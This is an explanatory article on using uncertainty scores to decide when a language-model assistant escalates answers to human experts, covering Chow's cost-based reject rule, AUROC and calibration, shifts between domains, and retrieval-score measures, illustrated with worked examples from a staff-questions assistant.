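# Measuring model uncertainty for escalation decisions: retrieval coverage, ensemble disagreement and confident errors

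## What does an escalation rule need from an uncertainty score?

Organisations rarely let a language model decide every case. A support assistant or content moderation system, for example, acts on most of the model's answers and escalates the rest, passing them to a person or to a slower, more expensive check. The escalation rule picks these cases using an uncertainty score, a number computed for each answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Nobody can directly observe the probability that a single answer is wrong, so builders use proxies, which are measurable quantities they hope will rise and fall with that probability, such as how often the model changes its answer when asked again. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in research on these scores, from grading finished answers to triggering an action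 such as more reasoning, a search or a request for human input.

### An assistant for staff questions

Some assistants answer staff questions from an organisation's own documents (leave policy, expense rules, IT manuals) and can pass a question to an expert in the right department. In a month-long pilot at Bloomberg, reported in *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 55 people from operations, legal, support and other teams asked one such assistant about 4,000 questions. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people and AI agents working together, sketches a 500-person organisation whose bot answers roughly 70% of questions adequately and escalates the rest. In one of its examples, an employee asks whether adoptive parents qualify for parental leave, which the policy document doesn't specify.

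The model did not learn these documents in training, so the software has to supply them. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In the version that *eSapiens* (2025) applies to company archives, the software first cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then converts each incoming question in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest, and puts them in the model's prompt with the question. The Bloomberg system instead sends the question to several document stores at once, each with its own search engine, and pools the top results. Either way, the search can miss the right passage, or the model can misuse a passage it has. The pilot produced links to pages that did not exist and citations of real documents that did not contain the claim. In 18% of its answers to about 500 questions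 drawn from the pilot, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary prompting cited at least one page that the search had never returned.

### The price of a review and the price of a mistake

Let *c* be the cost of having the expert review an answer and *L* the loss when a wrong answer goes out. If the answer has probability *p* of being wrong, sending it costs *pL* on average, and reviewing it costs *c*, assuming for now that the expert always gets it right. Escalation is cheaper when *pL* > *c*, that is, when

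$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a review costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100, the threshold for review is a 5% chance of error. An answer with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $3, so it should go straight to the employee. At 12%, the expected loss is $12, so the $5 review is worth paying for.

If the expert reviewer is wrong 2% of the time and those errors also cost $100, each escalation costs $5 plus an expected $2, and the threshold rises to 7%. In general, the threshold is *c*/*L* plus the reviewer's error rate. That error rate must be measured on escalated questions, which tend to be harder than average.

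The cost of a review relative to an error varies widely between applications. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of content moderation reviews from reviewers' hourly pay, and the cost of undetected errors from the business lost when customers leave. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error. Under the rule above, a review at that ratio is worth its cost only if the model's answer is more likely wrong than right.

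The rule comes from machines that read print. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published it in 1957 for readers of characters in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques, and returned to it in 1970; Ashok Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow gave the machine one option beyond the characters themselves, which was to reject. Each outcome carries a cost, possibly in dollars: $W_e$ for an error, $W_r$ for a rejection, $W_c$ for a correct reading. The machine should reject when the probability of the likeliest character falls below $1-t$, where

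$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

With costs of 100 for an error, 5 for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer, *t* is 5%. Raising the cost of rejection to 7, to allow for the reviewer's mistakes, raises *t* to 7%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the error probability falls. With a threshold of 20%, error probabilities of 4% and 12% lead to the same action. The estimate still has to fall on the correct side, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors.

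*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's formulation with two that don't assign a cost to review. One fixes a tolerable error rate and answers as many cases as possible within it, and the other fixes the share of cases to answer and minimises the errors. The paper proves that all three lead to the same kind of strategy: accept answers whose risk is below a cut-off, reject those above it, and, if necessary, choose at random among those exactly on it. A score can support this strategy without being a probability, provided it ranks answers by their true risk.

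An uncertainty score can rank answers by risk, and it can also give an accurate probability of error. An organisation that wants to set a fixed 5% cut-off in its software needs accurate probabilities, at least near 5%. If it has labelled cases for choosing the cut-off, the ranking is enough, though that procedure has its own conditions. It needs either accurate probabilities or labelled cases because, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes, a score alone doesn't set a threshold or guarantee an error rate.

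### Measuring the ranking

Suppose the assistant has produced 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the organisation escalates the 200 with the highest uncertainty scores. Those 200 include 60 of the wrong answers. The other 800 answers go out, and 40 of them are wrong.

The answer rate, the share of cases that the system answers without escalating, is 80%. The accepted error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong, is 40 in 800, or 5%, down from 10%. (Many papers call these two quantities "coverage" and "selective risk".) The experts also read 140 answers that were correct. Still, the 200 answers they read included 60 errors, while 200 picked at random would have included only about 20.

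The 5% in the cost rule applies to each answer separately, while the 5% accepted error rate is an average over all the answers that go out. At $5 per review and $100 per missed error, and with a reviewer who makes no mistakes, escalating 200 of the 1,000 answers costs $1,000 in reviews and leaves $4,000 in losses. The $5,000 total equals the cost of reviewing all 1,000 answers, because an average error rate of 5% is the break-even point. But if the ranking is any good, the answers just under the cut are riskier than that average and worth reviewing too. Suppose the next 200 contain 25 of the remaining 40 errors. Reviewing them costs $1,000 and saves $2,500, which lowers the total to $3,500 and the accepted error rate to 15 in 600, or 2.5%. Chow's 1970 paper shows more generally that when the probabilities are true, the threshold is a ceiling on the error rate among accepted cases, and the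 actual rate is usually lower.

All these figures depend on where the cut falls. To compare scores without choosing a cut, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random; the AUROC is the chance that the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(u(\text{wrong}) > u(\text{right})\bigr),$$

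with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often one would win a bet on which of the two is which. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If the assistant's score took only two values, one for the 200 escalated answers and a lower one for the 800, its AUROC would be 0.72.

That result is ordinary. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published AUROC values for factual question answering and finds most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. It also simulates using such scores to decide which answers to withhold, starting from a 25% error rate. With an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the error rate among accepted answers to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%. The staff assistant would send those correct answers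 to an expert for review.

### Measuring the probability

The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though an answer that scored 20% now scores 10%. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual error rates. If the scores are well calibrated, about 10% of the answers with a stated error probability of 10% should be wrong.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition in terms of confidence and accuracy; in terms of error it comes to the same thing. Sort the *N* answers into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of errors, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

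$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{error rate}(B_m) - \text{mean score}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

Here are four scores the assistant might have given to the same 1,000 answers, and the result of applying a fixed 5% threshold to each.

| Score on the 200 | Score on the 800 | AUROC | ECE | Answers above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.72 | 0 | 200 |
| 4% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.084 | none |
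| 60% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.18 | all 1,000 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | all 1,000 |

The second and third scores rank the answers as well as the first, so either would work with a different cut-off. No cut-off would make the last score useful, because it is the same for every answer. It is still perfectly calibrated, since it matches the 10% of all answers that are wrong. Yona and colleagues give the example of a constant confidence of 0.6 on answers that are right 60% of the time.

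Real models come close to this. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small open models (up to 7 billion parameters) on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions they could compare the confidence the model stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how widely actual accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. After adjustment for calibration, the stated figures stayed near the overall accuracy of 28%. Someone choosing by calibration error alone would have picked the score that was worse at finding mistakes. The models in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) showed the reverse, with confidence values that separated right from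 wrong answers well but were badly calibrated.

Builders can't look these properties up, either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Unclear questions and missing knowledge

An employee asks how much notice they must give before leaving. The handbook has one period for staff on probation and another for everyone else, and the employee doesn't say whether they are on probation. The adoption-leave question is clear, but the policy is missing. Researchers call uncertainty in the question or the data aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from what the model doesn't know epistemic. The older literature on rejection has a similar split, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes as ambiguity rejection (several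 labels are plausible) and novelty rejection (the case is unlike anything in the training data).

Under the cost rule, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty count the same, because a wrong answer costs $100 whatever the reason for it, but what should happen next depends on which kind it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more retrieval or training when it is epistemic. They follow the usual definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible, which seems too strong for an office, where the assistant can ask the employee about probation. An expert would have to ask the same thing, so escalating that question mostly wastes the expert's time. Bachar and colleagues built a version of this distinction into their moderation system. Besides "yes" and "no", the model can return a code for inconclusive evidence, which sends the case to a senior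 reviewer, or a code for an inconclusive definition, which prompts a change to the policy or further training.

### Where the scores come from

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one), and the uncertainty scores that need the least computation reuse those probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sets out one common formula, which takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a confidence of 0.74, and one minus that can serve as the uncertainty score. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that token probabilities vary with the length of the answer and mix doubt about its wording with doubt about its meaning. For example, a model may split probability between "25 days" and "five weeks"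 even when they are the same answer.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned on human feedback, though prompting alone does not reliably fix overconfidence. *LoMASA* (2026) reports the opposite for a sales assistant that picks from fixed options, so that an answer's probability isn't split among different wordings. Calibration error was 0.016 for token probabilities and 0.125 for stated confidence, which also ranked errors worse. Stated confidence depends heavily on how the model is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing, and the results barely correlated. Nearly nine in ten of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those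 cases the same model chose to pass when a wrong answer would lose it points.

The remaining sources need more computation or extra components. Self-agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. A model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer all ten times. The result is a confident error, a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score, which goes straight to the employee. Cross-model disagreement measures how far the answers of different models differ in meaning. Systems that use RAG can also measure retrieval coverage, which is how far the retrieved documents contain what the question needs. Bachar and colleagues combined several sources because earlier studies had found no single measure that was reliable across tasks and models. They fed token probabilities, stated confidence and the two "inconclusive"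 codes into a small regression model, trained on labelled cases to predict whether the answer was right.

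## Why does a confidence score that works in one domain mislead in another?

An uncertainty score depends on a model's inputs and outputs, but the error rate at a given score also depends on how hard the questions are and whether the documents are still accurate. So an organisation that uses the score on a new kind of question can see the same scores as before but many more errors.

### The share of wrong answers

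Suppose the staff assistant sorts its answers into "confident" and "unsure". It marks 90% of its right answers as confident, and also 30% of its wrong ones. On leave questions 5% of all its answers are wrong, and on IT questions 30% are. For 1,000 questions of each kind, the arithmetic is:

| | Leave questions | IT questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 300 |
| Right answers marked confident | 90% of 950 = 855 | 90% of 700 = 630 |
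| Wrong answers marked confident | 30% of 50 = 15 | 30% of 300 = 90 |
| Errors among confident answers | 15 in 870 = 1.7% | 90 in 720 = 12.5% |

At $5 per review and $100 per error, a confident answer about leave has an expected loss of $1.72 and should go straight to the employee. A confident answer about IT has an expected loss of $12.50, so an expert should read it first. The AUROC is 0.80 for both topics, so comparing AUROCs would not reveal this difference.

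In general, let *w* be the share of all answers that are wrong, *a* the share of right answers marked confident and *b* the share of wrong answers marked confident. Then

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{confident}) = \frac{b\,w}{b\,w + a\,(1-w)}.$$

If *a* and *b* are the same in the new domain, so that the assistant still marks 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones as confident, the organisation only has to find the new error rate, *w*. It could even estimate *w* without checking any answers, because the share marked confident is 0.9 − 0.6*w*. That share is 87% for leave questions and 72% for IT questions, so a drop to 72% would suggest an error rate of 30%. But the share would also drop to 72% if the error rate stayed at 5% and the assistant marked only 74% of its right answers as confident, perhaps because the new questions were wordier. Only 2.1% of the confident answers would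 then be wrong, and the organisation could send them all out without review.

Error rates can differ even more than this within one profession. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. Llama-3.1-70B got 92.5% right in clinical psychology and 34.2% in speech and language pathology, where no model did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. For a score with the same *a* and *b* as above, 2.6% of confident answers would be wrong in clinical psychology and 39% in speech and language pathology.

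### Right and wrong answers that score differently

In practice *a* and *b* change too. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 scoring methods by moving their thresholds between datasets. They used 500 labelled questions to choose thresholds meant to catch a given share of the wrong answers, then measured the share those thresholds caught on 1,000 trivia questions. Because this share is calculated only from wrong answers, a change in the overall error rate can't alter it by itself, so any change in the share means the wrong answers' scores have shifted.

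With Llama-3-8B, thresholds chosen on other questions from the same trivia set mostly missed their targets by 3 to 5 percentage points, averaged over all targets. Thresholds chosen on school maths problems did much worse. For P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, the average miss rose from 3.5 to 25.5 points. With GPT-4o-mini, several methods did no worse with the maths thresholds, but the average miss for LARS, which trains a small model on labelled answers, rose from 5 to 29 points. Only four of the 19 methods kept their average miss below 10 points in every test, including semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups.

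A confidence score can mislead when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. Bakman and colleagues found that typing errors and earlier chat messages did little harm to most methods, but an instruction to be confident made several of them worse at ranking wrong answers below correct ones. With GPT-4o-mini, methods based on token probabilities were affected most, and those that compare repeated answers were affected less. Anyone copying a threshold from one product to another should therefore check whether the two use the same prompt.

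Earlier machine-learning systems had the same problem. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues tested classifiers of images, text and online advertisements. Calibration got worse as the test data became less like the training data, and good calibration on familiar data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data.

A confidence score that works in one domain can mislead in another partly because models make different kinds of mistakes on different tasks. Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, had small models answer a question many times, then check and revise each answer. One of their scores measures how much the answers change between the two rounds. They tested whether it could identify questions that a model got wrong more than 30% of the time. The average AUROC was 0.84 on school maths problems,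 where a model can make an error in one step of a calculation and catch it when checking. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the average was 0.55, barely better than chance. For one of the four models it was 0.36, because that model's answers tended to change more on questions it usually got right.

### Long answers and questions with several right answers

Researchers designed most of these scores for short answers. One such score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If one token, such as the number of days in a leave allowance, has a probability of 0.3 and all the others have 0.99, the score is 0.66 for a three-token answer but 0.98 for a 100-token answer, although the number is just as doubtful. A threshold chosen on short answers would fail to flag the long one.

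One remedy is to score each claim separately. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways of doing so. In the simplest, the software splits an answer into claims and has the model answer the same prompt several more times. A second model then estimates, for each claim *s* and each new answer $y_j$, the probability that *s* follows from $y_j$. The claim's confidence is the average over the *m* new answers:

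$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Pr(s \text{ follows from } y_j).$$

This formula did as well as the more complicated methods or better. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) had ruled out repeated sampling for single claims because the new answers may diverge from the original and leave some claims out. The later results suggest this was too pessimistic. Still, a true but optional detail that the model mentions in one answer out of five will get a low confidence score under this formula.

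Questions with several right answers cause the opposite problem. A model asked for one component of the fire triangle might answer heat, fuel and oxygen equally often, which is as much as three answers can disagree, even though all of them are correct. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) introduced two sets of such questions, one of 468 and one of 2,553, and used counts from Wikipedia to estimate how often each right answer should appear. It then tested whether uncertainty scores could rank questions by how far a model's answers were from those proportions. Semantic entropy ranked 73% to 91% of pairs correctly on trivia with a single right answer, depending on the model, but only 52% to 59% on the smaller new set and 57% to 67% on the larger. A score based on disagreement among three different models fell from at least 85% on the trivia to about 50% on the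 smaller set and about 59% on the larger.

These figures aren't error-detection rates, because a model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong even though its answers are far from the Wikipedia proportions. An escalation threshold chosen on questions with one right answer will send experts many correct answers once people start asking for examples or suggestions.

### Comparisons across specialties and error types

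Testoni and Calixto also compared scoring methods on their clinical questions, and no method did well throughout. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, was the best overall, but its quality varied with the specialty, the type of question and the model. It separated right from wrong answers less well on the question types that models found harder, where a hospital would most want a reliable warning. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model tuned on medical text, had the highest accuracy on questions about procedures (71.5%) but the worst ranking and calibration.

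Good ranking and good calibration often didn't occur together. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC and some of the worst calibration. Testoni and Calixto didn't recalibrate any scores. Recalibrating with labelled data might have fixed some of the calibration failures, but it couldn't have fixed the ranking in the same way. Each specialty had only 106 to 372 questions, so some of the variation between specialties is probably chance.

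In a larger study, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and return a probability for each. They asked the models whether texts contained particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction or a breach of instructions, using 9,852 items from six datasets. For each model and dataset, they subtracted the model's accuracy from its average confidence. The dataset accounted for 58% of the variance in this overconfidence gap and the model for 15%.

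The average gap was 7 percentage points when the models checked texts against a supplied source, and 14 points when they checked whether a response followed its instructions. Ranking was also worse on instructions, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.74 for source-checking. The smaller average gap doesn't make source-checking safe for every model. One of the five, gpt-6-luna, had a gap of 31 points there, so the other four must have had almost none on average.

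Liu and colleagues point out that their error types partly coincide with their datasets, since source-checking and instruction-checking each come from a single dataset. Two datasets covered both invented and contradicted facts. In one, all the models they tested were 12 to 18 points more accurate at spotting invented facts than contradicted ones, but in the other there was no consistent difference. A label such as "factual questions" is therefore too broad to show whether a score will carry over.

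High confidence was not a reliable sign of a correct verdict either. Gpt-6-luna gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 65% of its verdicts and was right on 77% of those. Gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model run for comparison, made 69% of its errors at that level of confidence, so a rule that escalated everything below 0.9 would have missed those errors.

### Same outputs, different truth

A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. Two companies might use the same assistant and the same handbook, which lets staff carry over five days of leave. One company still follows that rule, but the other raised the limit to ten days last month and didn't update the handbook. If an employee at each company asks about the limit, the documents, token probabilities, repeated answers and any second model's answers will be identical. A formula based on these signals would give "five days" the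 same score at both companies, even though the answer is wrong at the second.

Any score computed from this material has the same value at both companies, so it can't be the true probability of error at both. If 5% of answers are wrong at one company and 30% at the other, and the software has identical data at both, any estimate of the error rate from that data will be off by at least 12.5 percentage points at one of them. In statistical terms, the available data do not *identify* the error rate. To estimate it, someone has to check answers against the truth or assume something about how the answers relate to the truth.

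Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of a model's probabilities can distinguish a case where they match the truth from one where they are far from it. Suppose a model spreads its probability over *K* possible answers. If that spread exactly matches the true proportions of right answers, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is zero. But the model could produce the same spread when the only right answer is the one it gives the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/*K*, so the divergence is at least log *K*.

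If a question has only one right answer and no answer gets more than 40% of the samples, at least 60% of the samples are wrong. Agreement proves much less, because the samples might all be right or all be wrong. Tomov and colleagues therefore limit the possible rate of confident errors using the model's average log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over questions. Suppose a model counts as confident when its top answer has a probability of at least 99%, and this happens on 80% of questions. When a confident answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 1%, so the loss is at least 4.6. If the average loss is 0.2, confident errors can make up at most 0.2/4.6, or 4.3%, of all answers, which is 5.4% of the confident ones. If the average loss is 1, up to 27% of the confident answers can be wrong. Measuring the average loss requires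 labelled answers from the domain in question.

*Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most current methods are unsupervised clustering, because they measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other and ignore whether they are correct. It calls these methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality", which is right about the two companies but seems too strong in general. The AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected were mostly well above chance, and models do tend to vary their answers when they lack the knowledge. However, researchers learned this by checking answers, and the clinical and decision-model results show how much the link between consistency and correctness varies in strength.

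With certain assumptions, the organisation can estimate its new error rate without new labels. A common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of questions changes but each question remains as likely to get a wrong answer as before. Suppose the organisation has labelled 1,000 answers, 800 about leave with 5% wrong and 200 about IT with 30% wrong, and expects the two topics to be equally common next year. It can weight each labelled answer by its topic's new share divided by its old share. Leave answers then count 0.625 times and IT answers 2.5 times, which raises the estimated error rate from 10% to 17.5%.

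The 1,000 weighted labels give only about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. The weights are easy to find here only because there are two topics. For free text, someone has to estimate them, and no estimate is possible for a topic missing from the old data. An outdated handbook breaks the assumption behind the weighting, because the same question now has a different right answer.

Contradictions between models can also reveal errors without labels. If two models give contradictory answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. If they contradict each other on 20% of questions, their error rates must add up to at least 20%. This gives no upper limit, because the answers they agree on could all be wrong. It also depends on every question having a single right answer.

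### What a trained scorer carries over

The best evidence that a score can work across domains comes from scorers trained on labelled answers from many sources. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 32,419 answers that seven language models gave to questions from 20 benchmarks. The scorer estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right. Its AUROC was 0.862 on new answers from the same seven models and averaged 0.814 on answers from thirteen models not used in training, including GPT-6 Astra. *Pinocchio* also trained versions that each left out five benchmarks. Their AUROC averaged 0.875 on the omitted benchmarks and 0.877 on the others.

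Part of that success comes from separating hard benchmarks from easy ones. Suppose the staff assistant gets 5% of 500 leave questions wrong and 30% of 500 IT questions wrong, and every IT answer has the same high uncertainty score and every leave answer the same low one. Within each topic, the score can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5, but over the combined 1,000 questions its AUROC is 0.72. Hayes and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.863 for all benchmarks pooled, but an average of 0.793 when they looked at each benchmark separately, with a range from 0.557 to 0.958.

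The scorer did learn something about the answers themselves. On 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, it ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of 0.726. But it needed training data from models of varying strength. A version trained only on data from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models, and adding data from three weaker models raised the average to 0.814.

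The ranking carried over fairly well, but the probabilities didn't. On four unseen open models, the calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Hayes and colleagues reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.08 by fitting a curve from scores to probabilities on 100 labelled answers per model. Vashurin and colleagues similarly consider the raw values of scores that need no training good for ranking, but their methods for turning a score into an expected quality all rely on a separate set of labelled outputs.

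For an organisation with a 5% threshold, an average calibration gap of 5 to 8 percentage points is still at least as large as the threshold. Hayes and colleagues advise testing the scorer on labelled answers from the intended use, then refitting the probabilities if the scorer still ranks those answers well and retraining it if it doesn't.

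## Can retrieval scores show that the right documents were found?

When the staff assistant gets the adoption-leave question wrong, the collection may have no document on adoption leave, the search may have missed one that is there, or the search may have fetched the right page but the page leaves out what the employee needs to know. The phrase "retrieval coverage" covers all three problems, although they need different fixes. Someone has to write or upload a missing policy, while a second search with different words might find one that the first search missed.

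Researchers say that retrieved text has sufficient context if a plausible answer can be drawn from it, and judging that requires reading the text. The other two failures might show up in the search engine's scores. The search engine already computes these scores during retrieval, so an escalation rule could use them before the model starts writing, with no extra computation to produce them.

### How a dense retriever scores documents

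Search that compares lists of numbers is called dense retrieval. It treats the lists as vectors and ranks passages by how closely their vectors point in the question's direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

In the thesis *Methods for Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification* (Czech Technical University in Prague, 2026), Veselý contrasts this with keyword scoring such as BM25, which counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. BM25 works well for exact terms, such as a decree number, while dense retrieval is good at matching paraphrases.

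Developers train dense retrievers on questions paired with matching passages. If the matching passage scores $s_+$ and the passages in the comparison score $s_i$, a common training loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/T}}{\sum_i e^{s_i/T}},$$

where *T* is a constant. Adding 0.2 to every score for one question multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. Training of this kind rewards the retriever for putting the right passage above the others for the same question. It gives no reason for a score of 0.85 to mean the same thing on two different questions.

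Common software still applies fixed cut-offs to these scores. LlamaIndex's *Node Postprocessor Modules* documents a filter that drops passages below a set similarity, with 0.7 in the example. LangChain has a built-in search option called *similarity_score_threshold*, and Google Cloud's *Filter searches by document-level relevance* describes thresholds for both keyword and similarity search. An older LangChain page, *Similarity Score Threshold*, recommends a cut-off because nobody knows in advance how many passages a question needs, so these filters weren't necessarily meant to measure confidence. But if a team lets the assistant answer whenever any passage scores above the cut-off, the cut-off also serves as an escalation threshold.

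### Two questions with the same top score

Suppose the collection holds a dozen editions of the employee handbook. One employee asks how many days of leave staff could carry over in 2023, and another asks who approves travel to a client. The five best passages for each question score as follows.

| | Carry-over in 2023 | Client travel |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 |
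| Top score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Score gap | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation | 0.007 | 0.102 |
| Normalised standard deviation | 0.009 | 0.157 |

The top score is $s_1$, and the score gap is $s_1-s_k$, the first score minus the *k*-th (here the fifth). The standard deviation measures how far the *k* scores spread around their mean. Dividing it by the mean absolute score gives the normalised form, known as NQC (normalised query commitment):

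$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s_i-\bar s)^2},\qquad \text{NQC}=\frac{\sigma}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}|s_i|}.$$

A 0.7 cut-off lets through all five passages on carry-over and one on travel, so both questions pass. The other measures clearly distinguish the two questions. On travel, one passage scores well above the rest. On carry-over, the retriever has found a cluster of near-identical pages and has little basis for preferring the 2023 edition, which may not be among the five. Neither the gap nor the training loss changes when something raises all of a question's scores equally.

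Successful searches can also have a small gap. If five pages all give the right answer, for example, their scores will be close together. Veselý plots two successful searches with gaps of only 0.034 and 0.019 between first and tenth place, close to the 0.015 and 0.013 of two failed ones. The mean of the top three scores minus the mean of ranks 11 to 30 did separate these four searches, at about 0.05 for the successes and at most 0.027 for the failures.

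### The Magnitude Mirage

Query performance prediction means estimating whether a search succeeded when nobody has judged the results, and it is older than dense retrieval. In *The Magnitude Mirage*, Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) tested six measures for doing this on 11 retrievers (BM25 and ten neural ones) and 28 datasets. Four datasets require little more than matching by meaning, twelve involve conditions about time, and twelve require logical or mathematical reasoning. A search counted as a success if at least one relevant document appeared in the top *k*, with *k* = 25 for the main results. AUROC here measures how well a measure's scores separate successful searches from failed ones.

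| Task | Top score, range over retrievers | Top score, average | Score gap, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 0.58–0.75 | 0.689 | 0.748 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.47–0.65 | 0.584 | 0.662 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.52–0.61 | 0.552 | 0.622 |

Holdcroft and colleagues attribute the decline to what retrievers learn. A passage can be very close in meaning to a question and still fail to meet one of its conditions, as the 2024 handbook does for a question about 2023.

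Using the gap instead of the top score helped on all three kinds of task, and this change mattered far more than the choice among measures of spread. With neural retrievers on semantic matching, the spread measures mostly scored within 0.02 of each other. BM25 was an exception, as the gap scored only 0.526 on temporal questions while NQC scored 0.602.

The improvement is real, but 0.622 is still a poor ranking. These figures are averages, and the improvement varied widely between question sets. On one set of theorem questions, the AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.770. On law questions it rose from 0.404 to 0.511, from below chance to about chance. On workplace questions, which are the closest in the study to the staff assistant's work, the gap added almost nothing (0.662 to 0.670).

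Two choices in the study's design make every measure look better than it should. Each AUROC compares searches within a single dataset, so it doesn't test whether a score means the same thing across subjects, which is where scores tend to fail. The study also counts a search as a success if a relevant document ranks 20th, even if the assistant puts only five passages in its prompt. Requiring a relevant document in the top five changed little on logical reasoning, where the gap's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 depending on the retriever.

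Better retrievers' scores also predict success poorly. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested 14 retrievers on the same logical-reasoning benchmark, BRIGHT. The best, Diver, scored 29.4 out of 100 for ranking quality, about twice BM25's 14.5. Yet Diver's top retrieval score predicted success with an AUROC of 0.584, slightly below BM25's 0.602. These results don't independently confirm the Mirage results, because the two studies' top-score figures are identical to three decimals for most of the retrievers they share.

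### From the right documents to the right answer

An escalation rule has to catch wrong answers, so failed searches matter only when they cause one. Holdcroft and colleagues therefore tested the whole process, from search to answer, on BRIGHT's 1,384 questions. Qwen3.6-27B answered each question from the top five documents and was told not to refuse, and GPT-4o graded the answers against the benchmark's reference documents. The study then ranked the questions by top score or by gap and measured accuracy on those ranked highest. The paper's text mentions 11 retrievers for this test, but its results list 14, and the averages below cover all 14.

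| Answer rate | Right answers, ranked by top score | Right answers, ranked by gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no abstention) | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
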